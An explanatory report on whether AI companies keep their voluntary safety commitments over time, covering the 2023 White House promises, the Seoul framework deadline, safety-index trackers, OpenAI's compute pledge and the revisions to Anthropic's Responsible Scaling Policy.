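# Are AI safety mechanisms maintained after public attention fades?

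## What does it mean for a safety mechanism to decay?

AI safety mechanisms are ongoing arrangements that AI companies announce to reduce or reveal the risks of their systems. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta publish documents on what their models can do, have people attack the models before release, and run inboxes where outsiders can report faults. Much of this began as voluntary promises.

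A safety mechanism decays if it loses its function over time without an announced decision to end it. Companies often make safety promises while many people are watching. When six of them signed a safety accord at the White House on 29 September 2026, President Trump took reporters' questions on the driveway for about half an hour with the executives standing behind him, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). In a poll earlier that month, about 73% of respondents worried that AI companies weren't doing enough to prevent serious harm. The arrangement needs people and money for years after the reporters leave.

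### What each mechanism needs

A reporting channel lets users, researchers or staff report a flaw, an incident or misconduct. The visible part is a form or an email address, which costs almost nothing to keep online. The expensive part is employing someone who reads the reports, works out which are serious and has enough standing in the company to get faults fixed. If the company also pays for reports, as in a bug bounty (a cash reward for each valid flaw), somebody has to renew the budget.

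A model card is a document published with a model that describes its abilities, limits and safety tests. Companies often call the longer form a system card. A published card needs little upkeep, but every new model needs its own tests and its own card, and the testers have to start early enough to finish before launch day. A company's model cards can therefore decay while every old card stays online, if the cards for new models come out late, with little detail, or not at all.

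Policy pages set out what a company will and won't do. The most important kind is the safety framework, which covers testing for dangerous capabilities and what the company will do if it finds them. A framework needs an owner, new versions as the models change, and staff to run the tests it describes.

In red-teaming, staff or outsiders try to make a system fail or cause harm so that the company can fix the faults. It probably needs the most resources of the four. It takes skilled attackers, outside experts in subjects like biology, access to the model before release, and time in the launch schedule.

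A red-team programme stops if everyone at the company forgets about it, but a forgotten web page stays up. This difference causes most of the difficulty in judging decay from outside, and decay is least visible in staffing. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, that nearly half the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within several months. This is one former employee's estimate and doesn't prove that any particular mechanism stopped, but departures on that scale can happen without any change to the company's website.

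### The promises behind them

Three sets of voluntary commitments stand behind many of these mechanisms.

The first dates from July 2023, when seven companies made eight promises to the Biden White House. ANSI's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023) lists the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined that September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability, according to a copy of the government's fact sheet on the Longterm Wiki. In the July text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), signatories promised to red-team every major new model within scope, with independent experts among the testers. They also promised to reward outsiders who disclosed weaknesses, through bounties, contests or prizes, or to add their AI systems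 to an existing bug bounty. With each significant release, they would publish a report covering the safety tests, the model's limitations and the results of adversarial testing. The red-teaming and reporting commitments apply again to each new model in scope.

The companies also intend their promises to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force." A signatory that stops keeping one of these promises before such a regulation covers it has therefore stopped too soon.

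The test is imprecise because "intend" is weaker than "will" and nobody defined which regulations count. It is fairly easy to apply at the federal level. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, described Congress as still at an impasse in September 2026, with the president opposed to legislation. Whether a state or European law counts is more arguable. Such a law might cover reporting but not bounties, so it makes sense to apply the test to each commitment separately.

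Calling a missing report a broken promise also requires settling which models the commitment covers. Where the July 2023 text mentions particular models, it applies only to those more powerful overall than "the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples. If "current" means July 2023, nearly every large model since then is in scope. If it means the day a model is released, a company with the world's second-best model doesn't owe a report. The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, instead compares models with the signatory's own most advanced model.

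The second set came from the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the text, lists sixteen signatories, including Samsung, the French company Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu. The UK government's page for the commitments (2024) records that more organisations had joined by February 2025. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France. The text has no end date, and two of its clauses matter for upkeep. Signatories must assign "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources" to the work, and they must publish any change to their approach, with their reasons.

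The third is the accord of September 2026, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name is grander than the contents: as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, explained, "super intelligence" is simply Trump's preferred term for AI. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, set out its four layers:

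- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, in training and after release
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls as well
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them

Three of the four layers check that something else still works, so they address decay more directly than anything in the 2023 text. However, the reports go to the board, and none of the four layers requires a company to publish them. Duball noted that the government announced no way of enforcing the accord, which Trump called "morally binding". Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the accord's first deadlines came only in December.

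Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed all three, and signing a new pact did not release them from the old ones. The 2023 commitments run until regulation replaces them, and Mascellino pointed out that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements.

### Five things that can happen to a promise

Some years after the announcement, a commitment will be in one of roughly five states.

- Kept. The company still does what it promised, at the pace it promised.
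- Openly revised. The company changes the commitment, announces the change and explains it. The Seoul text allows exactly this. An open revision can still gut a promise, and a reader may think it a bad decision, but the company has made the decision in public and critics can argue with it.
- Silently changed. The published wording changes or vanishes and the company doesn't announce it. Some silent changes are trivial (a corrected date, a new heading), so somebody has to compare the two versions and judge whether the substance moved.
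- Disappeared. The commitment drops out of the company's disclosures and the company reports no outcome. The old page may well still be there. The company has just stopped mentioning the subject, and this year's report has nothing where last year's had a target.
- Nominally alive but not working. The form accepts reports that nobody reads. The red team gets the model two days before launch, when it is too late to change anything.

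The last of these is the purest form of decay and the hardest to see from outside. Silent change and disappearance concern what a company publishes, so they are reasons to suspect decay, but sometimes that suspicion will be wrong.

A sixth possibility, which can be mistaken for the other five, is that the mechanism never started. At the Bletchley summit in Britain in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that three of the four had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute this access by late April 2024. A researcher who counts such a case as decay will wrongly blame the passage of time for a failure that existed from the start.

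### The page and the practice

OpenAI's Superalignment team shows how far work can fall short of a published promise. *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023) announced a new group, led by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The company pledged to use "20% of the compute we've secured to date" on the problem over four years. Compute is processing power, in practice time on specialised chips, and research teams compete for it.

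The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI told the remaining staff of about 25 that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other work. For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the team, who all said it never received anything close to 20%. It got a share of the ordinary compute budget, which the company reassessed every quarter, and managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budget rounds.

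These sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. Two former employees have said something similar under their own names. Leike wrote when he left that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Saunders (2024) told a US Senate committee that the team's leaders and many key researchers resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed. Both men had become disillusioned with the company, and neither gave a figure, but together with the anonymous sources they provide a fair amount of consistent testimony.

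OpenAI's 20% pledge was so loosely defined that it was hard to break and nearly impossible to audit. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first and nearly all the rest in the fourth. On the last reading, OpenAI had not broken the pledge by May 2024 and has until July 2027 to deliver. The pledge also covered only compute secured by July 2023, so if the company's total later grew fivefold, the whole pledge would come to 4% of the new total.

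In a 2024 letter published by Senator Brian Schatz's office, five senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the pledge and, if not, what percentage safety research was getting. According to NDTV, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied that the company would keep its promise of 20% for safety-related research over multiple years. NDTV also reproduced a 1 August post in which Sam Altman, the chief executive, said OpenAI was committed, "as we said last july", to giving at least 20% to "safety efforts across the entire company".

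OpenAI has a point, because it said in its 2023 announcement that it expected many teams to contribute, so it never promised all the compute to one group. But it did promise the compute to superintelligence alignment, and it described the new team's work as additional to existing work on the safety of current models like ChatGPT. Safety efforts across the company are a much wider category, and OpenAI could fill a good part of it with work it would have done anyway. This falls between an open revision and a silent change, because Altman gave the new wording in public but presented it as the old wording.

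Whether the pledge decayed depends on whether access to compute got worse over time, and Kahn's sources disagree about that. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when the board, with Sutskever's vote, fired Altman and a staff revolt brought him back. Another said the shortage had been there from the start, in which case the pledge belongs with the mechanisms that never worked.

The announcement is still on OpenAI's website, with an invitation to apply for a job on the team and no note that the team no longer exists. Companies rarely annotate old news posts, so this isn't a sign of bad faith. But a researcher who checked only whether the page was up would have counted the programme as active more than two years after it ended.

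It is just as easy to assume wrongly that a company has stopped a safety practice because it deleted a page about it. The company may have redesigned its website, merged one policy into another, or decided to stop advertising a deal with a previous government. In early 2025, Anthropic removed a page about its White House commitments, but the removal alone did not show whether red-teaming had continued. The government's copy of the 2023 text is now on an archived version of the Biden White House website, but the duration clause does not depend on who is president.

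A researcher needs separate evidence for the page that describes a safety mechanism and for the practice itself. Dated archived copies often show whether the page has changed. To check the practice, a researcher needs things that only a working mechanism produces, such as a card for the newest model or a reply to a report sent last month. When a mechanism produces nothing like this, as with the compute pledge, the evidence comes mostly from people who have quit.

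## What do trackers of AI safety commitments show?

A tracker is an outside project that records or scores whether companies keep their commitments. Most trackers are snapshots, which measure many companies at a single date, so they can't show whether safety mechanisms last. A company that scores 40% today may have fallen from 80%, risen from zero, or stayed the same since it signed. To tell which happened, a researcher needs a panel, which measures the same companies repeatedly with the same criteria, and few trackers of AI companies come close to that.

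### The White House promises, scored once

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight promises of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each a verbatim excerpt from the text. The red-teaming promise, for instance, became three indicators: whether the company red-teamed internally, whether it brought in outsiders, and whether the exercises covered all the listed risks. Two team members independently scored sixteen companies on every indicator, using evidence that was public by 31 December 2024, and the whole team settled disagreements. The companies were the fifteen that signed in 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024.

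The average score was 54%, according to the abstract of the version published at AIES, a conference on AI ethics. The body of that paper and the abstract of a fuller version give slightly different figures (53.3% and 53%). OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple scored lowest with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

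Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that hold what a model has learned. A thief who copies them has the model. The average was 17%, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero. (The body of the paper gives 22.9%, but the company scores it reports fit 17%.)

Results were uneven for the mechanisms that depend on people. Every company reported what its models can do, which also serves as advertising. Only OpenAI and Anthropic documented red-teaming across all the risks in the commitment. Only Google and Inflection gave enough evidence that they empower their trust and safety teams, which required naming such a team and showing that it had adequate resources or authority. OpenAI, the top scorer, did not meet that standard. The average score for third-party reporting, which covers bug bounties and similar rewards for outsiders, was 34.4%, and half the companies scored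 zero.

Wang and colleagues used only what the companies had published, and gave a zero whenever they found no adequate evidence. But apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish how they were keeping their word. A company could guard its model weights very well and still score zero because it had told nobody. This is quite plausible for security, since a detailed account of the defences would help an attacker. It is much less plausible for bug bounties, because a bounty that outsiders can't find attracts no reports. The eight zeros for bug bounties are therefore fairly good evidence that the programmes either did not exist or did not work.

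Some of the scores are too generous. The average for watermarking (marking AI-made audio and images so that people can recognise them) was 92.2%, largely because companies that make no audio or image models got the points by default. The average among the eight companies that do make them was 83.9%. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for constructive steps even when a company did something that contradicted them. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

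None of this can show change over time. Wang and colleagues describe their work as a one-off analysis, in contrast to sustained indices such as the one from Ranking Digital Rights, which has scored technology and telecoms companies since 2015. Their method can also hide decay. Their automated search asked what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, so a programme that ran for a year and then stopped could still earn a point. (The indicators tied to a particular model are safer, because there they looked at the company's flagship as of December 2024.)

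The method can also produce false alarms. The researchers found that companies "often deprecate documents on their websites", so a company can score zero for a practice it still follows. They did not count how often this happened, though a count would have been direct evidence of how long published commitments last.

The scores by signing date are poor evidence of how compliance changes over time. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0% and those that signed in September 2023 averaged 44.6%, but the commitments differ in age by only two months, and the two groups contain very different companies. The six highest scorers all signed in July and were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for companies building the most advanced models. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better.

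They published every score with a justification and references, so another team could repeat the exercise and use the original scores as a baseline for measuring change. Some of the differences would probably be noise, because the two original scorers agreed at first on only 75.6% of the combinations. A company whose score moved by one or two indicators, which are worth 3.3 percentage points each, might not have changed.

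In 2024, Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, Heikkilä likewise found more progress on red-teaming and watermarking than on third-party reporting. Her earlier check can't serve as the first round for comparison with theirs, because it relied on brief answers to a journalist, and a difference between the two results could come from the method alone.

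### Two editions of the AI Safety Index

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the closest thing to a panel dataset. It comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The fourth edition, published in July 2026, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains, with evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew about. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the domain grades.

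The previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), came out in December with evidence up to 8 November. For the 2026 edition, the institute kept all 35 indicators and added two, on safety incidents and on military use. Six of the seven reviewers in 2026 were also on the earlier panel of eight. This continuity makes a comparison worthwhile. Scores run from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, and one step, such as C to C+, is about 0.3.

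| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | −0.01 |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | −0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | −0.07 |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | +0.22 |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D− (0.88) | −0.24 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.98) | D− (0.87) | −0.11 |
| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | −0.52 |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) | −0.55 |
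| Mistral | not included | F (0.33) | none |

Seven of the eight companies in both editions scored lower in the later one, and their average fell from 1.56 to 1.39, about half a grade step. The changes among the top companies are too small to be meaningful. OpenAI dropped a grade because its score fell by 0.03 and crossed a grade boundary, and the 2026 report lists its new grade inconsistently, as a C in the scorecard and a C+ in the text.

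xAI and DeepSeek fell much further. xAI skipped the institute's survey in 2026, after answering it in every edition since the first. Taking part is one of the ten indicators for information sharing, and the answers also supply evidence for other indicators. xAI's grade for information sharing fell from C to D. Meta skipped the survey in 2025 but answered it in 2026, and its grade rose from D− to D+. A company that stops answering questions about safety has become less open, but it hasn't necessarily stopped testing its models. xAI also lost ground on governance and on its safety framework, so the missing survey probably doesn't fully explain its fall.

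DeepSeek's record suggests that the lower grades are unstable. It failed in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), got a D that December, and failed again in July 2026. It seems more likely that reviewers read thin evidence differently each time than that DeepSeek's practices improved and collapsed within a year. DeepSeek did not answer the survey in either of the last two editions. The institute acknowledged that its reviewers differed in how they judged governance at companies with little evidence. Some found hardly anything to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against a whistleblower at those companies.

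The risk assessment domain is the most relevant to decay because it covers tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing before release, and bug bounties. Its six indicators stayed the same, but grades fell at six of the eight companies, which looks like the decay that a panel should detect. Anthropic and OpenAI both went from B to C+, and Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud fell to F.

The reviewers' comments suggest another explanation, at least for the leading companies. According to the institute, these companies had maintained their documented evaluations, outside testing partnerships and bug bounties. Reviewers complained that companies define danger too narrowly, that they pay some of their outside testers, and that none had run human uplift trials (controlled experiments on how much an AI system helps people to cause harm) on its flagship model. Reviewers may expect more as models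 become more powerful, so a company could get a worse grade for the same programme. The domain also assesses each company's current flagship, so the two editions often judged different models.

Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B−, but one reviewer wrote that the company's "retreat on its safety framework has undermined safety frameworks across the board", referring to a weakened pledge to pause development. The grade reflects how good the framework is, and a company can go back on a promise and still have the best framework in the industry, so a rising grade is not evidence that a company kept its promises.

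Changes to the panel also add noise to the scores, since two reviewers left and one joined. If one of five reviewers grading a domain is replaced by someone a full letter stricter, the average drops by 0.2, about the size of Meta's rise or Z.ai's fall. Reviewers also chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't recalculate the scores using only the six reviewers who served both times. Publishing anonymised grades would solve most of this.

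Other objections concern the graders. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share serious concerns about advanced AI. This is a reasonable worry about the level of the grades, but a weaker explanation for changes between editions, since mostly the same people graded both. The institute's views also affect what counts as good conduct. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable. Neither the 2023 White House text nor the Seoul text contained such a promise.

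Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the approach penalises open-source developers. Mistral releases its model weights, so the businesses that use a model decide how to adapt it and which safety controls to add. Mistral has a point, because one indicator is whether a company stops users from removing safeguards through further training, and that is very hard to prevent once the weights are public. In December the institute also advised Meta to be more cautious about releasing weights. But openness doesn't explain why Mistral hasn't published the safety framework it promised in Seoul, which it could write whatever its release policy.

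Even a stable panel of reviewers would depend on what companies disclose. The Future of Life Institute acknowledged that it can't verify individual claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that more than half the companies now answer its survey, whereas few were interested at first. Participation has risen over the long run, but five of eight companies answered in December and five of nine in July.

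### The Seoul deadline

The Seoul promise of a safety framework is easier to check because it had a deadline, the French summit of February 2025. One review just afterwards could show who had missed it. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, did that review in its Seoul Commitment Tracker and found that ten of the sixteen original signatories had not publicly fulfilled the whole commitment. Six got an F, and Anthropic got the best grade, a B−.

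What happened after the deadline is more informative, because a framework that was never published can't have decayed. In December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twenty signatories to the commitments and twelve developers with published policies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, counted any published policy, whereas the Midas Project judged whether the contents met the promise, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

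Individual companies are a better guide. The Midas Project named Meta, xAI and Mistral among those that fell short. By that December, the Future of Life Institute credited both Meta and xAI with formal, published frameworks. Mistral still had none in June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline, and neither did Z.ai, which had signed under its old name of Zhipu. On this one promise, some companies improved after the summit, and the clearest failures are companies that never published a framework. The promise itself may have had little to do with the improvement, since the institute noted that companies were publishing fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached.

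A published framework can still be a poor one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. A company that adopted the best practices already in use at its peers would score 54%, three times the median of about 18%. The report also concluded that vague wording makes it hard to determine whether companies have kept their commitments. If a framework never specifies what the company will do, no tracker can show that the company failed to do it, as with OpenAI's compute pledge.

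SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in risk management, has rated these frameworks more than once, so its ratings could show change over time. In 2025 it gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both scored lower than in the first round, in October 2024. Their lower scores are evidence of change only if SaferAI used the same criteria both times. Even then, they would mostly reflect what the policies contain, rather than whether the companies follow them.

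SaferAI's ratings and the AI Safety Index are not fully independent. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence when grading safety frameworks for the index, although the institute's own reviewers did the scoring. If the two trackers agree about a framework, that should count for less than agreement between independent trackers.

### Trackers lapse too

AI Lab Watch, a website run by one person, Zach Stein-Perlman, scored leading AI companies on what they were doing to prevent catastrophe. In September 2025, Stein-Perlman added a notice to the site that said "I'm no longer maintaining this website." The notice left open the possibility that Stein-Perlman would return or hand the site over to someone else.

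This was an announced end, so it isn't strictly decay. But the practical result is similar, because the old scorecard stays available and a reader who misses the notice could take it for a current assessment.

The site wouldn't have supplied a long series of scores in any case. Stein-Perlman explained in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* that the last version replaced an older scorecard, with the content redone from scratch. That was probably the right decision for readers who wanted the best current assessment, but the new scores can't be compared with the earlier ones, because a company's score could have changed without any change at the company. Anyone who maintains a tracker faces this trade-off when improving its criteria.

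The lapse also affected the Future of Life Institute, which relied on AI Lab Watch for its list of companies' technical safety research and had to add the later papers itself for the 2026 edition. The institute named three projects as the most comprehensive efforts related to its own. Two of them, AI Lab Watch and AI Safety Claims, were Stein-Perlman's, and as of July 2026 neither had been updated since September 2025.

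Like the mechanisms they follow, trackers need upkeep. Someone has to collect the evidence again for each edition, usually with less publicity than the launch received. If trackers tend to stop when public interest drops, the record will be thinnest in the years when fading attention might cause safety mechanisms to decay. The AI Safety Index has instead expanded, from six companies in 2024 to nine in 2026, and the annual Foundation Model Transparency Index is another attempt at regular scoring. But a handful of small teams supply most of the evidence, so losing one leaves a noticeable gap.

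### What a snapshot can settle

A single check can show whether a company met a deadline, which is why the Midas Project could identify who had missed the Seoul deadline. It is also fairly strong evidence about mechanisms that only work in public, such as bug bounties. But it can't distinguish a company that dropped a practice from one that never adopted it. That requires earlier evidence about the same company.

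The two most comparable editions of the AI Safety Index are only seven months apart, and the White House promises were already more than two years old when the earlier edition appeared. A mechanism that a company launched in 2023 and let lapse in 2024 would have scored badly in both editions, so the comparison would show no decline.

A second round of scoring on the White House promises would cover much more of that period, and it wouldn't need to repeat all 480 scores. The percentages that Wang and colleagues reported imply that eight of the sixteen companies earned a total of 11 of the 32 points available on the two bug bounty indicators. The study's published references identify the evidence for each point. A researcher could check whether those eight companies' programmes still accept and pay for reports about AI systems. Any that had stopped without an announcement would be a clear case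 of decay.

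## Have safety policies stayed as published?

The leading AI developers have changed their safety policies a good deal since first publishing them. They announced and explained most of the changes, but they altered some important wording with little or no notice. Because the versions are dated, a researcher can fairly easily compare a 2023 text with a 2026 one without relying on anyone's grades.

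Many frameworks had no recorded changes by the end of 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the published documents, gave an update date for only four of the twelve frameworks: Anthropic's, OpenAI's, Google DeepMind's and xAI's. Anthropic has left the fullest record, listing every old version on its website. That makes it easier to criticise than a company that overwrites its old policies, so a long list of changes doesn't show that Anthropic has behaved worst.

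### The White House commitments

In early 2025, the Midas Project noticed that Anthropic had deleted its 2023 White House commitments, without announcing it, from the transparency page where it describes how it is meeting its voluntary promises. According to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025), co-founder Jack Clark then said the company still intended to honour the commitments.

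Anthropic (2025) listed the commitments again in a version of the page dated 28 August 2025, fourth among eight sets of voluntary commitments. Under each practice on the page, such as risk assessment or bug bounties, Anthropic names the related commitments, but it never names the 2023 White House text there. Readers can therefore learn that Anthropic still accepts the promises, but not how it thinks it is keeping them.

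Anthropic's own copies make it hard to tell when the list returned. An archived copy from Anthropic (2024) includes the White House commitments and gives 19 November 2024 as its last update. But it also describes the Anthropic Economic Index, a study of how people use AI at work, which Anthropic (2026) says it launched in February 2025. Somebody must have edited the page without changing the date, so the copy could come from before the deletion or after the restoration.

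The copies also differ in smaller ways. In the copy dated 2024, Anthropic promised a model card or addendum "with each new model release", but by August 2025 this had become each new model *family* release. That may be a correction, because the older copy also contained the narrower wording further down. The older copy also described two bug bounty programmes, one of them for "identifying model safety issues". By July 2026, Anthropic was describing programmes for security vulnerabilities and for flaws in its classifiers (separate filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs). If that list is complete, a researcher who finds that the model itself behaves badly may no longer be paid for reporting it. But Anthropic introduced the list with "including", so there may be other programmes.

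Anthropic now links to archived copies of the page for each half-year since January 2025. This is good practice, and few people would spot such changes without it. However, the page doesn't list what changed, so readers have to compare the copies themselves.

### Nine versions of Anthropic's framework

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Under the policy, if a model could do certain dangerous things, such as help people make biological weapons, Anthropic would have to adopt stricter safeguards. Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. Its models at the time needed ASL-2, and the next level was ASL-3.

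The policy reached its ninth version in July 2026, and five of the nine came out within five months. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) ends with a changelog going back to 2023. The company also posts notices on a separate updates page, where Anthropic (2026) promised to log all further changes. These are the main changes that loosened a rule:

| Date and version | Before | After | How Anthropic disclosed it | Type |
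|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024, 2.0 | Full tests after three months of improvements to a model | Full tests after six months | Changelog and updates page | Open revision |
| October 2024, 2.0 | May loosen its limits in an "extreme emergency" | May lower safeguards if a competitor nears a threshold without equivalent ones | Policy footnote, in neither list of changes | Silent change |
| March 2025, 2.1 | Will define ASL-4 before reaching ASL-3 | Will reconsider all thresholds when it upgrades safeguards | Changelog, but the updates page mentions only the new promise | Open revision, poorly announced |
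| May 2025, 2.2 | ASL-3 security excludes only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | It excludes all sophisticated or state-compromised insiders | Changelog and updates page | Open revision |
| February 2026, 3.0 | No training or deployment without adequate safeguards | Must delay only in certain situations involving competitors | Announcement with reasons | Open revision |
| July 2026, 3.4 | Shares unredacted risk reports with all regular-clearance staff | Shares them with at least 200 employees | Changelog | Open revision |

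In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished its latest tests three days late, and that some had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It explained that it was lengthening the testing interval because a three-month cycle had pushed teams to test often at the expense of testing well. This is a sensible reason, and Anthropic volunteered the failure, but it also doubled the interval immediately after missing a deadline.

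The unannounced change in the same version matters much more. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund traced the history of the policy's escape clause. In 2023, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an emergency, such as a reckless bad actor heading for "imminent global catastrophe". From October 2024, the policy said Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would also make the case for regulation to the US government.

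A new clause in a footnote made every safeguard in the policy conditional on what competitors did. Anthropic left the clause out of the changelog's list of the most notable changes and out of that month's notice on the updates page. In the changelog, it described the new version as "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards. A reader who relied on that summary and didn't read the footnote would have thought the pledge was unchanged.

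### The promise to define ASL-4

In the 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before its models reached ASL-3, and to stay one level ahead after that. This was meant to ensure that it always knew what the next set of safeguards required before its models got close to needing them. Strict rules are also much easier to write before a finished product is waiting for release.

Anthropic dropped the promise in version 2.1, on 31 March 2025. In the changelog, it said it had "decided not to maintain" the commitment because dangerous capabilities don't come in neat levels, so defining one level at a time added complexity for no benefit. On its updates page, it called the changes "minor updates" and mentioned the new promise to reconsider the thresholds at each upgrade, but not the one it had dropped. Less than two months later, it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards.

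When a journalist asked about this, an Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to the October 2024 revision, which had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic also pointed to the past versions on its website, where a document marking the edits discussed the change. The company later said it had defined the capabilities that would call for ASL-4. This is partly right, since the policy described some of those capabilities, such as substantially helping a state weapons programme. But the policy in force when Claude Opus 4 came out didn't contain the warning-sign tests for the next level that Anthropic had promised in 2023 to work out.

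Anthropic recorded the decision and gave a reason, so this counts as an open revision, but barely. Its notice about the same version left out the broken promise, and a company can't expect the public to find that in a redline.

Anthropic's later account also slightly understates its original commitment. In its February announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had deliberately left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined and "hoped to develop them in more detail" later. In 2023, it had committed to doing so by a deadline.

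### The pause pledge

Anthropic removed the policy's best-known promise in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quoted the original wording, which said the safety-level system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards fell behind. The new version separates the safeguards Anthropic will adopt whatever others do from those it recommends for the whole industry. Of the second group, Anthropic wrote, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

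Anthropic didn't lower any safeguard already in place. It promised to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons. But it changed its most demanding future safeguard, security good enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model's weights, from a requirement to a recommendation.

Anthropic must still delay in two cases. If it has a model that can automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, and clear evidence that nobody else will have one soon, it must delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models can make that argument, it must delay until it matches them.

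These two cases leave a large gap between them. In a close race with at least one careless competitor, neither applies and Anthropic can carry on, though this is when people would most want somebody to stop. In April, Anthropic clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks it should, as any company can.

Anthropic gave several reasons. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It had also found the capability thresholds much more ambiguous than expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it couldn't show that the risk was low, but the results weren't enough to show that the risk was high either. It also said that governments had moved slowly. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the heads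 of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, gave another reason for the change. He said the old rules had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities." Gallagher quoted this in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, along with Karnofsky's view that Anthropic hadn't made unreasonable calls under the pressure.

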